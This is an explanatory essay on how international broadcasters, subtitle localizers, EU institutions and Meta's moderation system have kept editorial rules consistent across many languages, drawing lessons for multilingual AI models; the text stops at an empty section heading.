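# How multilingual broadcasters and localizers governed editorial standards across languages, and what this suggests for AI

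## The organisations and the problem they shared

Editorial standards are a publisher's rules for what it may publish and in what form. They cover how much evidence a claim needs, which words to avoid, when to name the victim of a crime, and how much room each side of a dispute gets. A newspaper in one language can hold its staff to these rules because its editors read the paper. International broadcasters, localization firms and social platforms publish in dozens of languages, usually under one name and one set of rules, but nobody in charge reads more than a few of them. Broadcasters have worked on this problem since the 1930s, and developers of AI models now face a version of it.

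### State-funded broadcasters

The BBC World Service is the international arm of Britain's public broadcaster. The BBC broadcast in eight languages, including English, on the eve of the Second World War and in 45 by 1943. In *The BBC World Service's savings programmes* (2025), the National Audit Office counted 43 language services, which are departments that each produce output in one language. Their sizes vary widely. In 2024-25 the English service reached 81 million people a week, the Arabic service 39.5 million and the service in Igbo, a Nigerian language, 149,000. Jonathan Munro, the interim chief of BBC News, told MPs in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that the Polish service, which opened as a pilot in June 2025, has a staff of four.

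The licence fee, which British households pay for television, provided £221 million of the World Service's £358 million budget for 2025-26, and the Foreign Office provided the other £137 million. In UK Parliament's *BBC World Service* (2026), a written answer from October, the Foreign Office put its contribution at £148 million and the weekly audience for 2025-26 at 355 million, 13 per cent more than the year before.

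The Foreign Secretary and the BBC agree which languages the World Service offers and what targets it should meet, and the BBC cannot close a whole language service without the minister's consent. The BBC alone is responsible for the journalism, through its director general and board, under a rulebook that covers every language. The World Service had about 1,657 staff in July 2025, according to the National Audit Office, with 694 in the United Kingdom and the rest in 67 places abroad. A reorganisation the BBC announced in February 2025 moves more responsibility from London to regional directors.

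The United States built several networks. Voice of America, which dates from 1942, is part of the federal government. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL) is a private corporation that depends on a federal grant. In *U.S. Agency for Global Media*, a briefing for Congress, Weed (2021) counted 62 languages and an estimated audience of over 350 million across all the American networks. Voice of America accounted for nearly 50 of those languages and RFE/RL for 27, with some overlap. The U.S. Agency for Global Media directs Voice of America and funds and oversees RFE/RL, and the president appoints the agency's chief executive. After complaints about how the chief executive used his powers in 2020, Congress limited those powers and strengthened the networks' editorial independence. Since March 2025, the Trump administration has been trying to dismantle the system these figures describe. In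 November 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that the administration had unlawfully fired Voice of America's director, as Katz (2026) reported in *Appeals Court Rules Kari Lake Illegally Fired Voice of America Director*.

The two American networks also had different purposes, which affects how much variation to expect between languages. Voice of America set out to give foreign audiences accurate news that they could not otherwise get. RFE and RL, which began as separate stations in the early 1950s, hired émigré journalists from Central and Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union to report on each country's domestic affairs, as a substitute for its state-controlled press. The Polish and Romanian programmes therefore needed different contents.

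Deutsche Welle, the German equivalent, works in some 30 languages. The federal government funds it from taxes. By law, its director general is responsible for the programmes, and a broadcasting council, with members from parliament, government and civil society, monitors whether the programmes comply with the statutory principles.

### Localizers and platforms

Localization means adapting a text, product or policy to a language or country, beyond translating it. A localizer may have to change a date format, replace a joke that depends on a pun, or rewrite a warning to suit local law. Most localizers work for a client, who pays, sets the standard and puts its own name on the result. Netflix commissions subtitles in more than thirty languages and publishes a separate style guide for each. Microsoft offers Windows in about a hundred languages. In both cases, a manager at the client receives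 work that he or she cannot read well enough to judge, often from a contractor who subcontracted it to freelancers.

Exact wording matters more in institutional translation than in the other branches. The European Union has 24 official languages and pays for translators from its own budget, and the institution that issues a text is responsible for every version. Many organisations avoid disputes by naming one language version of a rulebook as the master text, which prevails when versions differ. The European Union generally has no master text for its legislation and treats all the language versions as equally authentic.

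Unlike both groups, platforms carry material written by their users. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, earns its money from advertising and offers Facebook's menus in more than a hundred languages. Its employees and contractors judge posts against one worldwide set of rules, with the help of classifiers, software that scores how likely content is to break a rule. Over-enforcement means removing or penalising content that does not break the rules, and under-enforcement means leaving up content that does. A company can make both mistakes at once, in different languages or in the same one. Wikipedia, by contrast, is funded by donors, and volunteers in each of its more than 300 language editions write most of their own rules, within a few that apply to all editions.

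### Accountable people who cannot read the output

Alhurra is the clearest example of the problem these organisations shared. The United States launched the Arabic television channel in 2004 and ran it from Springfield, Virginia. At a congressional hearing in May 2007, its executives admitted that none of the most senior among them spoke Arabic. Representative Gary Ackerman asked how they could then know that the channel was keeping to its mission. Joaquin Blaya, who sat on the board that oversaw the channel, replied that the managers asked Arabic-speaking employees what it had broadcast, according to *Unfriendly Views on U.S.-Backed Arabic TV* (Cooper, 2007).

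A year later ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, visited the studios. Its reporters saw the president, a former government auditor named Brian Conniff, standing outside an editorial meeting that he could not follow because his staff were speaking Arabic and nobody interpreted for him. No one translated the full broadcasts into English, and the supervisors' Arabic-speaking assistants sampled a tiny fraction of each day's output.

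Conniff replied that his news director and another employee kept him informed, and that he thought the system worked. This defence is partly reasonable, since the editor of any large newspaper also relies on deputies and reads only part of what they publish. But that editor can open the paper at any page, without warning, and judge it. Deputies who know this have a reason to report accurately on the pages the editor skips. Conniff could not check his deputies this way, so when something went wrong, he learned of it from the people who might have caused it or from outsiders.

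The volume of output made the problem worse. Alhurra and its sister radio network, Sawa, ran five channels around the clock, or 120 hours of output a day. Fifteen people would have to work eight-hour shifts to hear one day's output. The news director, Daniel Nassif, said he approved every guest on every show, but the State Department's inspector general doubted that one man could oversee so much.

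The channel's own remedy was to add a separate reviewer. Robinson reported in *Lawmakers Demand Close Oversight of US Arabic TV Channel* that Conniff told the 2007 hearing he had appointed someone to watch Alhurra and the other Arabic networks all day and report directly to him, outside the editorial chain of command. Conniff then had two accounts of the same broadcast from people with different interests. If the accounts disagreed, he would know there was a question to settle, though he still could not settle it by watching the tape.

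William Rugh, a former American ambassador to two Arab countries, told ProPublica that such a channel needs bilingual managers who also understand journalism. That is enough for a broadcaster in one foreign language, if it can find these managers. They were scarce. A State Department official explained at the 2007 hearing that the standard Arabic course took two years, while many Middle Eastern postings lasted one year.

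Hiring bilingual managers only partly solves the problem for a broadcaster that works in 43 languages. Munro told the Public Accounts Committee that the World Service's new head of editorial standards and quality "was recruited partly because he is an Arabic speaker", and that the new regional director for the Middle East also speaks Arabic. These appointments make sense given the public dispute at the time about the Arabic service's coverage of Israel and Gaza, but someone who reads Arabic and English still reads only two of the 43 languages. Even the Arabic output alone is large. Munro put the number of online articles the service published between October 2023 and the end of 2025 at 11,000, or about thirteen a day, not counting television.

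The managers usually rely on back-translation, in which someone translates the output into the managers' language so that they can check it. They can use it in control before publication, which means approving a text or programme before the audience receives it, or in review after publication, which means checking a sample of published output against the standard. Either way, they pay twice for each page they check, and they have to trust the second translator as they trusted the first.

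A columnist in The Spectator Australia suggested that the BBC could broadcast only in English, where it can be reasonably sure of its oversight, and turn its other language services into separate bodies. The BBC would then no longer directly serve most of the World Service's audience. Of the 313 million people the World Service reached each week in 2024-25, 81 million used it in English, so about 232 million used it only in other languages. Eight of its ten largest markets are countries with little media freedom, where people have few alternatives.

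### Wording, selection and the rule itself

"The Arabic service says something different" can mean several things, and each calls for a different response. An invented news item makes them easier to tell apart. Suppose that a newsroom in London writes the following:

> Soldiers shot two men dead near the disputed town of Orva on Tuesday. The army said the men were armed. Their families said they were farmers on their way home.

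Central copy is news that an organisation writes once, usually in English, for its language services to translate. The journalists who receive it rarely translate it line by line. They cut, add and reorder material as they translate, a practice known as trans-editing. The broadcaster might also have a rule against naming the dead before their families agree.

Two countries claim the town, and each has its own name for it. English has a third name, Orva, from old maps. The language of one claimant has only the national name, which the other side hears as a claim of ownership. A translator into that language therefore turns a neutral English sentence into a partisan one without adding an opinion or breaking a rule. Some such variation is unavoidable, because languages do not offer the same choices.

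Another language service changes the story through selection and emphasis. It opens with the families, moves the army's statement to the last line and adds a paragraph about a shooting at the same spot a year earlier. Every sentence is accurate, but the service's audience gets a story about soldiers who kill farmers, while London's audience got one about a disputed incident.

A third service publishes the names of both men within the hour. Its head decided years ago that listeners in that region learn of a death by telephone long before any broadcast, and would consider it evasive to withhold the names. The journalist on duty has translated faithfully and selected material sensibly, but is following a rule that London does not have.

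Back-translation makes some of these differences easier to notice than others. The partisan name of the town will probably be translated back into English as "Orva", so the manager won't see a problem. The reordered story looks sound on its own, and only someone who compares it with the central copy will notice the shift. The two names are easy to spot, but the manager can't tell from the page whether they are a mistake, a habit or an exception that someone with authority approved. To find out, the manager needs a written record of exceptions.

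Language services often deliberately select different material. The BBC's service in Dari, a language of Afghanistan, launched an education programme in 2023 for children without formal schooling, especially girls, after the Taliban takeover. The Serbian service followed the student protests of 2025. Neither choice was a lapse from a common standard. Such differences become a problem when an audience misses something it should have been told under that standard. In one such case, Munro conceded to the Public Accounts Committee that the BBC had produced some very good journalism for the first anniversary of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, "but not all of it surfaced on Arabic".

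In a working paper on BBC Arabic, the anthropologist Gerd Baumann and his co-authors divided the process into four steps: carrying information from the field to the broadcaster, translating it, altering its tone, and transmitting it to chosen audiences at chosen times. Translation corresponds to wording, transmission to selection, and tone partly to each. None of the four steps covers a change in the rule. Management sets the rule, which can stay the same through any number of translations.

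### One model, many languages

An AI developer is like a broadcaster with many language services and no heads of service. It trains one model, which answers in Swahili, Korean and Polish as well as in English. Several developers publish a behaviour specification, a document on how their models should act, but the people who write it cannot read most of the answers that users receive. All three kinds of variation can occur. An answer about the shooting at Orva has to use some name for the town and put some facts first, and the model may refuse a request in one language that it fulfils in another. At a broadcaster, a difference of that last kind usually traces back to a person who can explain it. In a model, it may be a per-language norm (a rule or default that the developer wants in one language and not in others) or an accident of training. The developer has no central copy to compare with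 the answer, and because each user gets a different text, there is no shared audience of native speakers to notice a mistake and complain. But the developer can put the same question to the model in forty languages in an afternoon and compare the answers, which no broadcaster could ever do with its newsrooms.

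## Which text binds, and what each language may change

Anyone deciding whether a language service has broken a rule needs to know which text contains the rule and who may change it. The BBC and Meta each hold every language to one master text. Netflix combines a common core with guides for each language, and the European Union has no master text.

### One text for every language

Under the Royal Charter and an agreement with the government, the BBC Board must set the standards in the BBC's Editorial Guidelines. These bind anyone who makes content for the BBC anywhere in the world, so the head of a language service cannot amend them. The 2025 edition covers subjects from impartiality and accuracy to war reporting and religion (BBC, 2025). The BBC consulted on it for six weeks in late 2024, published it in June 2025 and put it into effect on 1 September. The trade site 4rfv, in *BBC Publishes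 Updated Editorial Guidelines* (2025), put the usual interval between reviews at four to five years.

The BBC (2019) issued the previous edition in English and Welsh. With so few versions, the official texts are unlikely to contradict each other. The greater risk is that 43 departments will apply the same English text differently to sentences in other languages.

Apart from rulings on particular words, the BBC allows exceptions mainly through referral, which means asking someone more senior before going ahead. An editor who wants to depart from a guideline needs a senior editorial figure's agreement. The BBC's *Mandatory Referrals* lists the decisions that editors must always refer. A proposal to show the real moment of someone's death goes to the director of editorial policy and standards. A proposal to depict the Prophet Muhammad goes to a senior editorial figure, who must consult that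 director. These rules set who decides but leave the outcome open, so the same text can lead to one answer for a Persian news bulletin and another for a British documentary.

Under such a system, the head of service in the Orva example would have had to ask before deciding to name the dead within the hour, and someone outside the service would know about the exception. But referral works only if the local editor notices that a practice departs from the guidelines. Journalists who inherited the practice may consider it normal and never ask.

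In the introduction to its *Community Standards*, the rules for what users may post, Meta asks readers to treat the US English version as the "primary document" because it is the most up to date. The 2021 wording, in Facebook's *Community Standards*, was "master document". Meta employees decide on changes to the standards. In 2018 the company let a few reporters sit in on one of the regular meetings where staff discuss these changes. Close to 30 people attended, from the policy team and departments such as legal, communications and product, according to Fortune's *Facebook Tries to Bring More Transparency to Opaque Set of Guidelines* (2018).

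Meta publishes each rule change in English first. It estimated that the translations then took four to six weeks to complete (Meta, 2021), during which people reading in other languages saw an outdated rule.

Updating every language version sometimes took much longer. In December 2021 Meta changed its rule on posts that mention a banned organisation for an unclear purpose, from saying that it "may remove" them to making removal the default. Five months later the Urdu and even the British English versions still had the old wording. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its decisions on individual posts, discovered this while examining an Indian news outlet's post about the Taliban. Meta is bound by the Board's rulings on posts but not by its recommendations.

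In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post from a News Outlet* (2022), Meta traced the translation delay to a filing problem. Staff kept the draft of the section on the policy's purpose separate from the rest, and only the rest went to the translators on time. Meta promised to merge the drafts and audit its translations every quarter. The delay had not caused the removal of the news outlet's post, and Meta accepted that the removal was a mistake under the English rule too.

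Even a prompt translation of the public rule would not have told users the full standard, because moderators also work from internal guidance. The public rule defined praise of a banned organisation as speaking positively about it, but the Oversight Board found that the internal guidance covered anything that "makes people think more positively about" the organisation. An accurate news report can have that effect, so a newspaper editor who had read the public rule in Urdu would not have known the test a moderator would apply.

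### Rules that users could not read

Punjabi speakers had no translation of Meta's rules until Meta lost a case before the Board in April 2021. The previous November, during mass protests by Indian farmers, a Facebook user had shared a 17-minute interview from the Punjabi-language outlet Global Punjab TV. In the post's text, the user accused the RSS, a Hindu nationalist organisation with close ties to India's ruling party, of threatening to kill Sikhs. One person reported the post for "terrorism". A moderator removed it under the rule against supporting dangerous organisations, and Meta's software automatically restricted the user's account. Meta said it could not hear an appeal because the pandemic had left it short of reviewers.

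Meta restored the post after the Board selected the case for review. Meta had never designated any of the groups in the post as dangerous, and it could not tell the Board which words the moderator had objected to. In any case, the user had criticised the RSS, not praised it.

The Oversight Board's *Punjabi concern over the RSS in India* noted that 30 million people in India speak Punjabi, yet neither Meta's Community Standards nor its moderators' internal guidance existed in the language. The Board expected this to confuse users and make moderators' mistakes more likely. It did not show that the missing translations had caused the mistaken removal, which Meta blamed on the length and complexity of the video. The user had broken no rule in any language, so translating the public rules would not have protected the post, but it would have made it easier for the user to argue that the removal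 was wrong.

The Board recommended that Meta translate both texts, restore human appeals to pre-pandemic levels, and publish error rates by country and language. Meta agreed to translate the public rules. It had finished the Urdu version by November 2021 and expected to finish the Punjabi version by the end of the year, followed by Marathi, Telugu, Tamil and Gujarati. The Oversight Board (2022) later counted new translations into 15 Asian and African languages, including Punjabi, Farsi and Hausa, and estimated that they let around 800 million people read the rules in their native language. By August 2022, Meta had 68 translations of the standards (Meta, 2022).

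Meta refused to translate the internal guidance. The Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2022* lists three decisions, on posts in Punjabi, Burmese and Arabic, in which the Board had asked for translations. Meta replied that its moderators were all fluent in English. This answers only part of the objection, because moderators who understand the English rule on praise still get little help from it in deciding which Punjabi expressions amount to praise, and two moderators may decide differently. However, Meta would have to keep every translation of the internal guidance up to date, and it had already struggled to do this with the public text.

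### No version prevails

European Union law protects people from rules that the Union has not published in their language. In *Skoma-Lux* (2007), Czech customs officers had fined a wine importer under European rules that had not yet appeared in Czech in the Union's Official Journal. The Court of Justice, the Union's highest court, held that the authorities could not enforce such obligations against individuals in the Czech Republic, even if those individuals could have learned of the rules by other means. The Oversight Board's complaint in the Punjabi case rests on the same idea, but no comparable principle binds a private company like Meta.

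The equality of the languages goes back to the Council's Regulation No 1 of 1958, which made Dutch, French, German and Italian the first official languages. To amend a law today, the European Commission normally proposes the change, and the European Parliament and the Council of member states' ministers must both adopt it. Officials usually draft in English, but the draft has no priority once the law is in force. Specialist lawyers compare the language versions, and the Union publishes them together. Translators therefore do their work before a change takes effect, rather than afterwards as at Meta. If someone later finds an error in one version, the institutions can correct that version alone.

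Sometimes two versions impose different duties, and a court has to decide between them without a master text. In the leading case, *Stauder* (1969), the Commission had allowed member states to sell surplus butter at a reduced price to people on welfare, who had to present a coupon. Two of the four language versions, including the German one, required the coupon to show the buyer's name, while the other two only required it to refer to the buyer in some way. Erwin Stauder, who lived in Ulm, objected to having to give his name to a shopkeeper to get the discount.

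The versions were split two against two, so the judges could not have followed a majority. They held that nobody may read one version in isolation, and that a court must consider all of them together with the author's real intention and the purpose of the measure. This measure was meant to ensure that only people on welfare got the butter. A coupon could do this without a name on it, so the judges chose the less burdensome reading. They added that the Commission could not have meant to impose stricter duties in some countries than in others.

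In *CILFIT* (1982), a dispute between Italian wool importers and the health ministry, the Court of Justice turned this method into a duty for national judges. A country's highest court normally has to refer an unclear point of European law to the Court of Justice. It may decide the point itself if the answer is obvious, but under *CILFIT* it had to bear in mind that all language versions are equally authentic and that interpreting a provision involves comparing them. The Union had seven official languages then. With 24, hardly any judge could compare every version properly, and the Court of Justice relaxed the duty in *Consorzio Italian Management* (2021). National judges do not have to examine every version, but they must take account of the differences they know about, especially those that the parties have pointed out and verified.

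In practice, the Union depends on someone who reads two languages and has a reason to compare the texts. A company facing a large tax bill has such a reason and can pay a lawyer to look. A German who reads only the German text can't be sure of its meaning, because a court may interpret it in the light of the Dutch. Someone who reads Meta's rules in Urdu can't be sure of their meaning either, but the Urdu text can never affect how Meta reads the English one.

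Equal authenticity would be hard to copy without a court. The judges in Luxembourg can spend a year or more on the meaning of a phrase, and every national court must follow their ruling. A newsroom has to decide before the next bulletin, and a moderator has far less time.

### A common core with a guide for each language

Netflix avoids most conflicts between versions by covering different questions in separate documents. Its *Timed Text Style Guide* contains the general requirements for anyone who writes its subtitles. A subtitle has at most two lines, normally stays on screen for between five-sixths of a second and seven seconds, and may use only characters from a list Netflix supplies. Netflix also tells translators to follow the guide for their own language.

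The language guides mostly cover matters that depend on the writing system or local convention. Under Netflix's *Japanese Timed Text Style Guide*, translators write acronyms such as BBC in full-width letters, which are as wide as a Japanese character, and deliver their work in a particular file format. Netflix's *Basque Timed Text Style Guide* limits abbreviations to cases where space is short and refers translators to Euskaltzaindia, the Basque language academy, and the Basque government's dictionary of abbreviations for details. If the academy changes its advice, Basque subtitles can change without any decision by Netflix. Other guides leave more to the translator. The abbreviations listed in Netflix's *Hindi Timed Text Style Guide* are only suggestions.

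Netflix limits what its language guides can change. It often gives translators a template, a subtitle file in the original language with the timing already done. Its *Subtitle Template Timed Text Style Guide* lets translators in each language adjust the timing so that viewers can read comfortably, but only within the company's timing rules. A Basque translator may therefore keep a long line on screen after the English one would have gone. For trailers and other extra material, the *Supplementals & Marketing Assets Timed Text Style Guide* leaves acronyms and the number of characters to the language guides, but forbids converting currencies in any language. A debt of ten thousand dollars therefore stays in dollars in Japanese and Basque, even if viewers have to guess how much that is.

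Netflix controls both the general rules and the language guides. It writes the guides in English, with examples in the language each one covers, so a new general rule can apply to every language without waiting for translations. If a general rule and a language guide conflict, Netflix can say which to follow, since its requirements hold "unless otherwise advised".

The arrangement suits subtitles partly because speakers of a language tend to agree on how to write an acronym, or accept an academy's advice. Wikipedia leaves far more to each language edition, and OpenAI's localization rules similarly have to separate what an AI model may change between languages from what must stay the same. This is hardest where speakers of a language disagree about the local custom.

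### A global rule and a Dutch custom

Zwarte Piet, or Black Pete, is the servant of Sinterklaas, the saint who brings Dutch children presents in early December. The people who play him have traditionally painted their faces black and worn Afro wigs. In August 2020 Meta classified blackface caricatures of Black people as hate speech and banned them everywhere on Facebook. That November it released a video in Dutch to explain what the ban meant for Zwarte Piet.

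On 5 December a user in the Netherlands posted a 17-second video of a child meeting Sinterklaas and two Piets in blackface, with a caption that began "happy child!" Fewer than 1,000 people saw it. One of them reported it, and Meta removed it the next day. The user appealed, saying that the post was for the child and that the colour did not matter.

The rule treats any use of blackface as an attack, whatever the user intended, unless the user is condemning it or raising awareness. In the Oversight Board's *Depiction of Zwarte Piet* (2021), the members accepted that the user had meant no harm and that the festival was part of Dutch cultural life. They also agreed that Meta may not restrict speech merely to spare people offence. They disagreed about whether the post risked more than offence.

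The majority upheld the removal. It relied on a United Nations committee, which had found that many people of African descent experience Zwarte Piet as a vestige of slavery, and on the Dutch Ombudsman for Children, who had concluded that the figure can contribute to bullying and exclusion. There were also reports of Black children being afraid to go to school during the festival. The majority was concerned about the combined effect of many such posts, which warning labels would not have prevented, and did not argue that this one video had frightened anyone. It also doubted that moderators could reliably judge each user's intention at Facebook's scale. Finally, it gave weight to what the rule still allowed, including news coverage and Piets without blackface. The family could therefore change the costume and post again.

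A minority would have given more weight to the user's freedom of expression. It found no adequate evidence linking this video, in which the child was having a good time, to the harm Meta wanted to prevent. It also worried that "cumulative harm" could justify almost any ban on offensive material, since no single post has to be harmful. Meta had consulted more than 60 outside experts and groups about the rule, but the minority thought the company had said too little about how many came from countries that celebrate Sinterklaas. Finally, the minority argued that the Dutch were still debating the custom and that a foreign company's ban might distort or replace that debate.

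The minority has a point that much of the evidence concerns the custom itself, in streets and schools, and shows less about what a family video on Facebook adds to the harm. But the minority asked for a "more nuanced policy" without explaining how thousands of moderators would apply one. The majority's reasoning also depends more on local facts than its result suggests. It called the experience of Black people in the Netherlands crucial to the decision, so the ruling is weaker support for enforcing the same rule in a country where nobody has documented such harm.

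An exception for Dutch posts in a language guide would not have resolved the disagreement. The Black children in the Ombudsman's findings live in the Netherlands, and many presumably speak Dutch. The video also had viewers in Belgium and on the Caribbean island of Curaçao, where Dutch is an official language and most people have African ancestry. The exception would have applied to them too, based on a custom that many of them may reject.

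Meta left the post down because the Board had upheld its removal. The Board had also asked Meta to explain the reasons for the blackface rule and to tell users exactly which rule they had broken, since the Dutch user had learned only that the post was hate speech. Meta's *Case on depiction of Zwarte Piet* (2021) records that the company added a definition of harmful stereotypes to its policy in June 2021. The new paragraph did not mention blackface. On its own page about the case, Meta explained the harm of blackface mainly through American history after the Civil War.

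Meta also began to tell users what type of hate speech it had found, though not which specific rule they had broken. For example, it would tell someone who posted blackface that it considered the post dehumanising. Meta introduced these notices in English, and in November 2021 it said it was testing them next in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

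## Central news copy and its translation

For decades, one newsroom in London wrote the news for all of the BBC's language services. This gave the services less freedom in their bulletins than a common rulebook would have, because journalists who follow a rulebook still write their own sentences.

### One newsroom for every language

The newsroom drew on the international news agencies, the BBC's correspondents and BBC Monitoring, a department that follows foreign media. The newsroom's editors picked the stories and wrote each one in English. Messengers then carried the items and the bulletin's running order through Bush House, the World Service's headquarters, to the language services. The staff of each service translated the items and broadcast them in that order.

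Podkalicka (2010), in *Translation*, collected the memories of people who had worked this way. Budhwar, a former journalist in the Hindi service, recalled that the staff could not edit an item or move it up or down the bulletin. As the deadline approached, they sometimes had to run with the copy to a studio on another floor or in another building.

A language service with its own story also had to send it through the newsroom. Olexiy Solohubenko, later an executive editor at the World Service, gave the example of events in central Russia. A journalist who knew about them took the story to a newsroom editor, who probably knew less about it. The editor looked at the story and wrote a piece in English, and the journalist had to wait for that piece to come back before broadcasting it.

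Under this system, the services reporting the shooting at Orva would all have led with the same facts, and none could have added the names of the dead. The translator still chose the words, so the partisan name of the town would have reached the audience. But a manager could read the English copy to learn roughly what the Persian service had broadcast, without paying for a back-translation.

Caistor, another long-serving member of staff, thought the BBC did not trust the language services to be impartial, and said it advertised for "translators not journalists". If the BBC did hire people for their languages alone, that would have given it good reason to keep the writing in the newsroom.

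The BBC was much less strict about background. Regional departments employed talks writers, who explained in English what lay behind a story or why it mattered. The language services could translate these pieces or ignore them. Solohubenko remembered that sometimes no second person had checked the pieces. Dave Page, a former talks writer for the Asian-language services, described a partnership. He said that much of what he wrote distilled the knowledge of the services' own staff, and that they decided what went out. The BBC therefore controlled the plain facts and their order much more tightly than analysis, where a writer's opinions have more room.

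### Services with their own reporters

The arrangement came under pressure in the early 1990s, when local stations began to rebroadcast BBC programmes on FM. Listeners could now compare the BBC with stations that covered their own country's politics. Solohubenko said it became impossible to ignore regional and national stories. A newsroom writing global news for everyone could hardly supply such stories for each country. The BBC retrained many of its translators as journalists and let the services produce more of their own material.

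The change took years. openDemocracy's *Whose news is it anyway?*, which reports on a London debate, describes 27 World Service newsroom teams of bilingual journalists. A reporter might write three versions of one story: one for people who knew the local background, one for everyone else who spoke the language, and one in English. Liliane Landor, who was in charge of the language services, accepted that the versions would differ in language and focus, but not that the BBC should report a subject such as gay marriage more "sensitively" for Arab audiences.

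Accounts differ on how much translation remained. Mustafa, a World Service journalist quoted by Podkalicka, said in 2009 that 90 per cent of his team's output was original. In the same year, a BBC analysis found that the services' websites relied mainly on translations of its English news, because the smaller teams could not produce enough themselves. Radio and the web differed, and "original" can mean different things. In Aktan and Nohl's *International Trans-Editing*, Hüseyin Sükan, the head of the Turkish service, estimated that "maybe 20 %" of its work was translation. For most of the rest, his staff combined several BBC and agency reports into a new story, and others might count much of that work as translation too.

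Aktan and Nohl spent a day with the BBC's Turkish service in 2008 and saw how it had become faster. Two people prepared the website overnight, and the morning producer then updated the stories and checked the language, since they might have been written in haste. If an important story would take too long to translate, the producer on duty published part of it and completed it later. The journalist who had set up the site said that it sometimes carried updates before the much larger English team's site did. To gain this speed, the BBC gave up a safeguard: one trans-editor now decided alone what to keep from the English, and a colleague might not look at the result until it was online.

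The services also lost some contact with each other. Staff remembered Bush House for the conversations that people from different language services had in its lifts, canteen and club. Those conversations had informally spread common professional standards. The BBC later moved Hindi online journalists to Delhi and much of the Portuguese-language team to São Paulo. Santosh Sinha, an editor who worked with many of the services, feared that they would come to feel remote from one another.

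### One election story in four languages

Central copy survived, and by 2008 it was kept in an electronic pool of English reports that any service could use. The newsroom controlled the pool, and the language services could rarely add anything significant to it. *Many Voices, One BBC World Service?* (Cheesman and Nohl, 2010) examined what the services did with this material when they were free to change it.

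Their team monitored the websites of six language services from 4 to 8 November 2008, the week Barack Obama won the American presidency. Researchers who read the languages identified stories that drew on the BBC's English reports and translated them back into English with notes. The paper follows one report in detail, "Obama assembles White House team", published on 6 November. The choice was largely a matter of chance, since four of the six services happened to have used it.

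The English report opened with Obama inviting Rahm Emanuel, a congressman and former adviser to Bill Clinton, to be his chief of staff. It then covered other likely appointments, the handover of power and the latest election results. The table compares the five versions, with all lengths measured in English translation.

| Version | Words (approx.) | Share of English length | Segments | The service's resources for the election |
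|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 550 | 100% | 23 | The BBC's worldwide network of correspondents |
| Arabic | 600 | 109% | 18 | Permanent US correspondent, extra staff sent over, five people on the website at a time |
| Persian | 400 | 73% | 15 | Washington office, three correspondents, commissioned articles |
| Turkish | 320 | 58% | 16 | One producer sent over, one US freelance, one person on the website |
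| Tamil | 120 | 22% | 4 | No correspondents or freelances, telephone interviews with Tamil experts |

Counting words in translation makes the versions easier to compare, since Turkish and Tamil often express in one word what takes several in English. A wordy translator could still explain a small difference, such as the one between English and Arabic, but not a story five times as long as another. The Turkish figure overstates how much of the English report survived, because several of the 16 segments are explanations the trans-editor added.

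Among the four language services, those with larger budgets produced longer versions. The Arabic journalist had colleagues to share the work and could add quotations from elsewhere. The Turkish website had a single producer, for whom every extra paragraph delayed another story. The Tamil service broadcast for only half an hour a day and had nobody in the United States to do further reporting.

With only four services and one story to compare, however, the effect of money is hard to separate from that of editorial judgement. Budgets limited what each service could do, and editors decided what to do within those limits. Sharika Thiranagama, who studied the Tamil site, found that it covered the whole election mainly for its relevance to Tamils and for America's role in the world, so even a richer Tamil service might have had little interest in the next treasury secretary. The Persian service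 stopped at 400 words, though it could presumably have afforded to match the Arabic service's 600.

### Additions, cuts and changes of meaning

Many of the changes simply helped readers. The English report opened with Obama's name and did not explain the chief of staff's job until its ninth sentence. All four services made clear at once that the story concerned the United States and that Obama had been elected president. They also left out the telephone call between Michelle Obama and Laura Bush. Three removed every name from the list of people running the transition, and the Arabic service kept only John Podesta, adding that he directed a "leftist" research centre.

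Some of the help was misleading. The Arabic and Turkish trans-editors described the chief of staff as the highest authority or personality in the American government, although the vice-president ranks higher. The Arabic version also called Obama's inauguration a "coronation". Cheesman and Nohl call this nostrification, which means presenting something foreign through a familiar concept that does not fit it.

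The Tamil version shows how a shortage of space can change the meaning of a story. In English, critics said that Emanuel's appointment could deepen the division between the parties, which Obama had promised to heal. The Arabic, Persian and Turkish versions kept this objection. The Tamil trans-editor left it out, but reported speculation that Obama might appoint Republicans and added that he was considering experienced people for the treasury. Tamil readers therefore got a more favourable picture of the new president. Cheesman and Nohl could not tell whether the service admired Obama or had merely tried to make four segments coherent, and a manager checking for political bias would have had the same difficulty.

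The trans-editors also changed the order and emphasis. Robert Gates, the defence secretary who might keep his job, appeared in the fourteenth sentence of the English report but in the fifth segment in both Arabic and Persian. His department was fighting wars near many of those readers, so mentioning him earlier made journalistic sense. The Persian trans-editor dropped the CIA's briefings of Obama, while the Turkish one ended the story with them, directly after a sentence about the first black president. Cheesman and Nohl detect irony in this ending, in which the candidate of change inherits the old instruments of power, but a tired producer could equally have just left the paragraph there.

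Quotations are easier to judge because they can be checked against what the speaker said. The Arabic version omitted the description of Obama as black, but ended with two quotations that were not in the English report. In one, Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, took pride in the country's progress on race. The quotation stopped before she said, "That work is not done". The Persian version reported Justin Webb, the BBC's Washington correspondent, as saying that Americans had closed the door on their country's "nationalist history", but Cheesman and Nohl found no source for the remark.

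But a quotation that is missing from the central copy may still be genuine. In another story, Aktan and Nohl found that the Turkish service quoted Webb as saying that nothing would be the same again and that America would change in every respect, while the English report had only a bland paraphrase about a "profound impact". They treated the quotation as the trans-editor's intervention, but Cheesman and Nohl reproduce a passage from Webb's blog of 4 November that closely resembles it. The Turkish journalist may have gone to a better source. Someone who compared the story only with the central copy would have marked the quotation down as an embellishment.

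The most useful distinction in Aktan and Nohl is between changes that readers can see and changes that they cannot. When the Turkish service wrote "the American central news gathering agency CIA", readers got both the name and the explanation, and could judge whether they matched. But readers could not see what had been left out. In an English report, John McCain said his opponent, Obama, had been wrong to oppose sending extra troops to Iraq, and accused him of lacking the knowledge to be commander-in-chief. The Turkish trans-editor kept the accusation and cut the point about troops, so McCain seemed to be insulting Obama without giving a reason. Similarly, an English report that North Korea "said it planned to restart" its nuclear activities became a Turkish report that it had announced it would restart them. Aktan and Nohl found few such lapses in the five stories they analysed.

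Despite these differences, Cheesman and Nohl concluded that the services told the same story in different ways. The services covered the same main events and avoided blatantly taking sides. But the election was an easy test, as Cheesman and Nohl concede, because most of the world was pleased about it. People in Tehran or Chennai were unlikely to complain to the BBC about its treatment of Rahm Emanuel.

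### Two reports on a blackout in Gaza

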